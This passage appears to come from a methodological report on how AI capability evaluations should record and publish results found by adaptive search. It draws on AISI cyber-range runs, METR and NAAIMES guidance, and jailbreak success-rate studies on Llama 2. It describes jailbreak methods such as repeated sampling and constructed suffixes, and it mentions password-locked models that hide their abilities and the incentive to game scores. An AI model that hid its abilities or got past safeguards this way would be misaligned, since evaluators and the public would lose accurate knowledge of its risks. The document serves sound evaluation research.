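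AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Here the lower ends of the intervals for the two newer models are well above 50%, so a dozen runs are enough to show that they have the capability, at least under the conditions of the test.

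Those conditions included a faulty router setting that let the models reach protected parts of the network from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines as AISI had intended. More runs would not have exposed this kind of error, because it helped every run equally. The results show what the models can do starting partly inside the network, and AISI plans to test this starting position and the intended one separately. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do.

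Repeated attempts on this range were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest run at about $50. At $168 a run, one success would cost about $560 on average with a model that succeeded only 30% of the time. A high failure rate would therefore be the wrong reason to place such a model below a safety threshold.

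GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. If it made 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, and all of them failed, its true success rate in that configuration could plausibly be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 92% of the time. AISI also noted that a better agent program, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve results on the range. Ruling out the capability would require more runs and a wider search.

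## What to record and publish

The upper limit of 22% on GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate assumes that the model made 12 attempts on AISI's hardest range. If it made only three, a true success rate of up to 63% would be plausible. Readers can't calculate either limit if they are told only that the model never succeeded. To interpret a score found by search, they also need to know the configurations that lost, the rule that picked the winner, and the tasks on which they all ran.

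### What a reader needs

The table lists what an evaluator should publish with a score found by adaptive search. Its examples come from the search over 20 configurations with 10 runs each.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The quantity claimed, including the budget per run and the number of attempts | A 30% success rate for one attempt becomes 83% for five |
| Every configuration tried, including abandoned drafts, with the runs and tasks for each | Six passes in 10 give a lower bound of 30% for one configuration and 17% for the best of 20 |
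| The rules for choosing the winner and for stopping, and when she wrote them down | A search that stops at the first score of 60% never reports less than 60% |
| Whether the search reused tasks | Corrections for the number of configurations can fail if it did |
| The search score beside the held-out score, with an interval | The gap between them estimates the inflation |
| The default configuration's score on the same held-out tasks | A drop in the winner's score may only mean that the new tasks are harder |
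| How she graded runs, and which ones she repeated, repaired or left out | Grading errors and selective repeats can survive a fresh test |
| What the search varied and what it left untried | A held-out score can't reveal a configuration that nobody built |

A single log can supply most of this, with one row per run giving the configuration, task, result, tokens used and purpose. With the full log, a reader can estimate how much of the winner's lead is real and compare two configurations task by task. The 20 search scores alone would let them compute little more than a Bonferroni bound.

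The most recent official guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), recommends a similar log. NAAIMES is a network of AI institutes and agencies representing nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance advises evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or final test, and to record the model version, the code version and the company serving the model, since the same model can have materially different capabilities when different companies serve it. It also advises them to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one.

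### Defining the quantity

If a report gives only a "success rate", readers can't tell which of the five quantities described at the start the evaluator means. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how misleading this can be for attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests succeed. They argue that two such rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

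One of their cases is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack ran each harmful request under 49 combinations of settings, generated eight responses with each, and used a separate model to pick the most promising of the 392 responses. The second spent 500 steps constructing text to add to the request, then generated one response. The 89% is roughly the share of requests that succeed at least once in 392 attempts, while the 31% is the share that succeed in one. If every request were equally hard, a success rate of 0.6% per response would be enough to reach 89% in 392 attempts.

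Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings mattered, using 100 harmful requests and 49 responses per request under each combination. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on each attempt, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. A request that goes from 0% to 3% per attempt has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

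Repetition alone can raise a score, which is another reason to give the default configuration as many attempts as the winner. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specially designed attacks had reached 88% on that model, also counting the best of about 50 attempts. The two studies graded responses differently, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but repetition alone produced most of the sophisticated attack's apparent benefit.

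Developers publish both single-attempt scores and scores that allow several attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' practices, includes results under "pass@5", the chance of at least one success in five attempts. A reader who compares a pass@5 score with another company's single-attempt score may mistake a difference in counting for a difference in capability.

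A report should also state whether its score estimates the model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes between the two.

### Grading errors and repeated runs

Fresh runs remove luck from the winning score, but they don't remove a consistent error in grading. If a grader recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, a configuration with a true success rate p will score on average

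t × p + f × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader grades 80% of each system's responses correctly. One system still scores 60% and the other 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

A search can favour configurations whose runs the grader scores too generously. Suppose two configurations both have a true success rate of 30%. On the first, the grader recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures, so the average score is 48%. On the second, the figures are 76% and 16%, and the average score is 34%. The search will usually pick the first, and its held-out score from the same grader will also be about 48%. To detect this, the evaluator has to check a sample of the winner's graded runs by hand, and she should publish the error rates. Error rates averaged over all configurations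 could hide the problem.

Repeated and repaired runs cause a similar difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a way to handle them in guidelines published in March 2024. METR divides failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as refusals, crashes and badly formatted prompts, are easy to fix and unrelated to underlying ability. Real failures have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have an easy fix that might make the model worse at other tasks. Even during the final test, an evaluator may fix a spurious failure by rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure or counting the run as a success, but she leaves real failures alone at that stage.

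This protects against missed capabilities, but a mistaken diagnosis inflates the score. Suppose the winner passes 15 of 50 fresh runs, and the evaluator labels 10 genuine failures as spurious. If she reruns them, about 3 will pass and the score will rise from 30% to 36%. If she counts them as successes, it will rise to 50%, which is the developer's threshold in the earlier example.

METR accepts this asymmetry deliberately. It says that evaluators should never use their discretion to exclude or repeat runs in a way that lowers the total score, and that a much lower score after such changes is evidence of gaming. A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards has a reason to find faults in successful runs. The best protection against both errors is to publish the score before and after repairs, with a reason for each change, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on the changes.

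### A model paragraph

Suppose the evaluator has finished her search and a fresh test. A poor report would read:

> With optimised prompting, the model broke into 60% of the practice networks.

Here is a better report of the same work:

> This result estimates how often the model breaks into a practice network of this type in a single run, using one fixed prompt and at most 2.5 million tokens. The evaluators tried 20 prompts, each once on the same ten networks, for 200 runs. The first was the default prompt, and they wrote each of the others after seeing the earlier scores. They had decided beforehand to stop after 20 prompts and choose the one with the most passes, taking the earlier prompt in a tie. They chose prompt 14, which passed 6 of 10 runs (60%). They then ran it once on each of 50 new networks, where it passed 15 (30%, 95% interval 19% to 44%). The default prompt passed 12 of the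 same 50 (24%, interval 14% to 37%). Prompt 14's lead of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval from −7 to +19. A run counted as a pass if the model retrieved a hidden file, and the evaluators read the transcripts of all passes to check for shortcuts. They did not exclude or repeat any runs. They varied only the wording of the prompt and did not try additional tools, a larger token limit, repeated attempts or further training, so the result does not show the most that a determined user could achieve.

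The drop from 60% to 30% is about what luck alone would produce in a search of this size. The comparison with the default prompt gives no firm evidence that the search improved anything. The interval for the lead comes from the networks where the two prompts had different results. The winner alone passed seven of these networks, and the default alone passed four. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 55% of the time.

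A report can also mislead in the opposite direction:

> In a test on 50 new networks, the model succeeded 30% of the time, well below the 50% threshold.

The figures are correct, but the sentence presents a result from one prompt as a measure of the model. A developer might then decide that the model needs no extra safeguards, although nobody has tested it with a debugging tool or a larger budget.

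### What existing guidance asks for

METR (2024) published an example protocol in which evaluators do elicitation on development tasks and then run the model on separate test tasks. In 2026, NAAIMES was still referring evaluators of AI agents to that protocol, along with newer sources. METR's elicitation guidelines follow the same division and call for the highest-performing version of the model and agent program, but they don't specify which tasks to use to choose it. An evaluator who chose it on the test tasks and reported the best score would reintroduce a smaller winner's curse, as with a shortlist.

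METR also treats a much higher score on the development tasks as a possible sign of overfitting, and suggests testing a version less tuned to those tasks. But a gap of 28 points is ordinary in the 20-configuration search, even if no prompt fits the search tasks particularly well. To judge whether a gap is unusually large, a reader needs to know how many versions were compared and how many runs each had.

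METR is more thorough about untried configurations, asking evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do significantly better on the test tasks. Evaluators don't have to rule out every improvement, since METR accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might find a large one within a week. Ideally, another team later tries to improve on the result. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has learned to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. If the search can't recover those abilities, its failure to find a capability in another model is only weak evidence that the capability is absent. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet tried the method in a full evaluation.

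In the public summary of its elicitation protocol, AISI tells researchers to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent data leakage from the test tasks into the search. AISI's researchers also report negative results to one another, mainly to avoid repeating work. These reports would also give them a count of failed configurations to publish.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers explain in their reports how they chose their thresholds and discuss possible under-elicitation. It says the reports "may include" error margins or confidence intervals. Its advice on matching elicitation to realistic adversaries reduces the risk of missing capabilities but not the risk of inflating scores.

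NAAIMES says that using the same data for tuning and for final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of tasks, with a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and refers to AISI's protocol for details. The guidance is mainly for automated tests that don't involve agents, although NAAIMES says many of the practices apply to agents too. It doesn't cover how to interpret results.

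| Guidance | Number of configurations tried | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 guidelines | Not requested | Yes, on a separate test suite |
| AISI, public summary of the protocol | Not mentioned, though researchers share negative results | Not mentioned by name, but the summary covers data leakage |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not requested | Not requested |
| NAAIMES | A record of every setting tried, but no count beside the score | Yes |

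NAAIMES built on a NIST draft that was open for public comment until the end of March 2026. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes a section on analysing and reporting results but doesn't list the individual items.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, its Appendix 3 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers and minimises under-elicitation. NAAIMES adds that evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Neither summary mentions a count of configurations or a held-out score, though it would be hard to reproduce a search without knowing which configurations the developer tried. The European Commission's *Safety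 & Security Chapter* exempts "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests during development, from Appendix 3. Developers may do much of their prompt tuning then, so a count that starts with the formal evaluation could be too low.

### Practical objections

Cost is a reasonable objection to the fresh tests, but recording the search adds little, since software can log every run as it happens and counting configurations needs no additional runs. In the model paragraph, the fresh tests of the winner and the default add 100 runs to the search's 200. At $168 a run, the median Help Net Security gave for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's range, the fresh tests would cost $16,800 and the search $33,600. An evaluator who can't afford both fresh tests should test the winner first, because she compares its score with the threshold. She can also shorten the search, since holding back 40 of 200 runs made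 the winner less than one point worse in the earlier example.

Evaluators may be shorter of time than of money. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessing a model close to a threshold can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and it has doubts about writing detailed plans beforehand. Evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so a fixed plan could commit them to a bad test. But an evaluator only has to decide three things before the search: how she will choose the winner, when she will stop and which tasks she will hold out. A pilot study of the kind AISI recommends would expose many of the flaws. If she changes the plan later, she can report what she changed and whether she had already seen the scores.

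A stronger objection is that publishing the winning prompt for a cyberattack or biological weapons task might give a malicious user the information they need. A detailed list of untried methods could also suggest where to look next. Most of the checklist doesn't require such details. Without revealing any method, evaluators can report that they tried twenty prompts, all on the same ten tasks, and publish the scores, the stopping rule and a broad statement that nobody tried additional tools.

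The evaluator can show the full log to a reviewer in confidence. METR proposes that a third party read the transcripts of the final test and check the explanation for each failure. The European Commission chapter scales the level of detail in reports to the risk, and applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to information that developers send to the EU's AI Office. The public then has to trust the reviewer, but outsiders can still use the published counts to check whether the claimed result is plausible.

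Some evaluators have too few tasks for any of this to give a precise answer. With 20 tasks, NAAIMES's suggested split would leave four to six for the final score. If the winner passed two of five, the 95% interval would run from 12% to 77%, which is too wide to show whether the true pass rate is above a 50% threshold. NAAIMES notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

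If she uses all 20 tasks for the search instead, she should say that she has no held-out score and whether she reused the tasks to write new prompts. The number of configurations she tried then matters more, because any correction depends on it. She can still report that a model completed a task at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour, often serves as this kind of existence proof, which doesn't need a success rate.
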